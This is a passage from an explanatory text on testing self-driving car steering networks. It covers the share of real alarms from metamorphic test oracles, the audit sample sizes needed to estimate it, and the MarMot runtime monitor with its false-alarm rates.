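| 90% | 8% | 26% | 64% |
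| 95% | 16% | 43% | 79% |
| 99% | 50% | 80% | 95% |

At a fault rate of 2%, about 96% of the images must keep their label for half the alarms to be real. People found that 85% of DILLEMA's images kept their label for pedestrians. With that percentage and the same fault rate, about 18% of the alarms would be real.

The share of alarms that are real also falls as the network improves. If retraining halves the fault rate from 2% to 1%, the number of alarms drops only from 68 to 59, and 15% of those 59 are real. A developer who counted alarms would think the retraining had achieved little.

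The oracle also wrongly passed the other 50 images with a van in the lane, where the network kept its old steering but should have moved over. The network therefore made 68 mistakes, the same as the number of alarms, but only 18 of those mistakes raised an alarm.

### How large an audit has to be

To estimate the share of real alarms, r, to within a margin m with 95% confidence, the tester has to check about

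n = 1.96² · r(1 − r) / m²

randomly chosen alarms. If r is around 26%, a margin of 10 percentage points takes 74 alarms and a margin of 5 points takes 296. A tester who has no idea of r should assume 50%, which requires 97 or 385. With only 68 alarms, it is simplest to check them all.

Passes and alarms need separate samples, since a joint sample can contain too few of one or the other. For example, RMT's driver study had flagged only about 5% of its sampled pairs with a single pedestrian. DeepTest found 130 false alarms but did not check the passes. In the van test, 50 of the 932 passes are mistakes. A random sample of 20 passes would include none of these mistakes about a third of the time, while a sample of 60 would include none only about 4% of the time.

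Sixty passes are enough to reveal the problem but too few to estimate how common it is. Three mistakes among them would be consistent with about 10 to 130 in the whole set. If a sample of n passes contains no mistakes, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so showing that it is below 1% takes 300 passes with no mistakes.

These numbers hold only if the images are independent. A van that appears in 30 consecutive frames of one video is closer to one case than to 30, so the tester should sample scenes and check one frame from each. Sampling each network and alteration separately also helps, because in a simple random sample of 100 DeepTest alarms, about 65 would come from Rambo in fog.

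Reviewers should decide on the acceptable steering before they see the network's output, because a plausible output could influence them. They can measure the van's position in the image and calculate the gap. They should keep unclear cases in the results. If they find 26 of 100 alarms real, 60 false and 14 unclear, between 26% and 40% of the alarms in the sample are real.

### Checking relations while the car drives

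*MARMOT* (Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues, 2023) uses metamorphic relations to warn of failures during a drive. Its monitor, MarMot, gives the driving network both the camera image and an altered copy, but only the output for the real image steers the car. Under four of the relations, the steering should stay the same when the copy is darker, noisier, blurred or different in contrast. Under a fifth, mirroring the image should reverse the steering. MarMot combines the deviations from the expected steering over the last ten images and raises an alarm if the result exceeds 1.1 times the highest value from normal driving.

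If a real van is in the way, the darkened copy should lead to the same steering as the original, so MarMot can check the steering without being given the correct angle, 2.5°. However, it would raise no alarm if the van had no effect on the network's steering in either image.

The researchers tested MarMot on recordings from a small robot that followed coloured tape on a floor. The mirror relation gave a warning before every failure caused by a badly trained network. For failures caused by image effects such as fog and noise, it gave a warning in 35% of cases on one circuit and 65% on the other. In normal driving, it raised no false alarms on the circuit where the researchers had set the threshold, but it raised them on three laps of the second circuit, in about 14 minutes of driving. When the researchers added disturbances that the robot could cope with, the relation raised alarms on up to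 53% of laps.

A false alarm in a laboratory takes a reviewer a few minutes to check. In a moving car, an alarm could lead the car to hand control to a human driver, slow down or stop, which are the responses Ayerdi and colleagues mention. An unnecessary stop in fast traffic can cause a collision. Ayerdi and colleagues did not measure this risk, because they ran the monitor on recordings and its alarms had no effect on the robot.

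Three false alarms in 14 minutes would add up to nearly 1,300 in 100 hours. If a car had about one real failure in that time, fewer than one alarm in a thousand would be real, even if the monitor never missed a failure. A car's false-alarm rate could be very different from this robot's. Ayerdi and colleagues suggest raising the margin above the normal maximum from 10% to 20% where false alarms are especially undesirable. The monitor might then warn later or miss more failures. With the image effects, the robot left its track only about five to seven seconds after the disturbance began, so a later warning would leave little time to respond.
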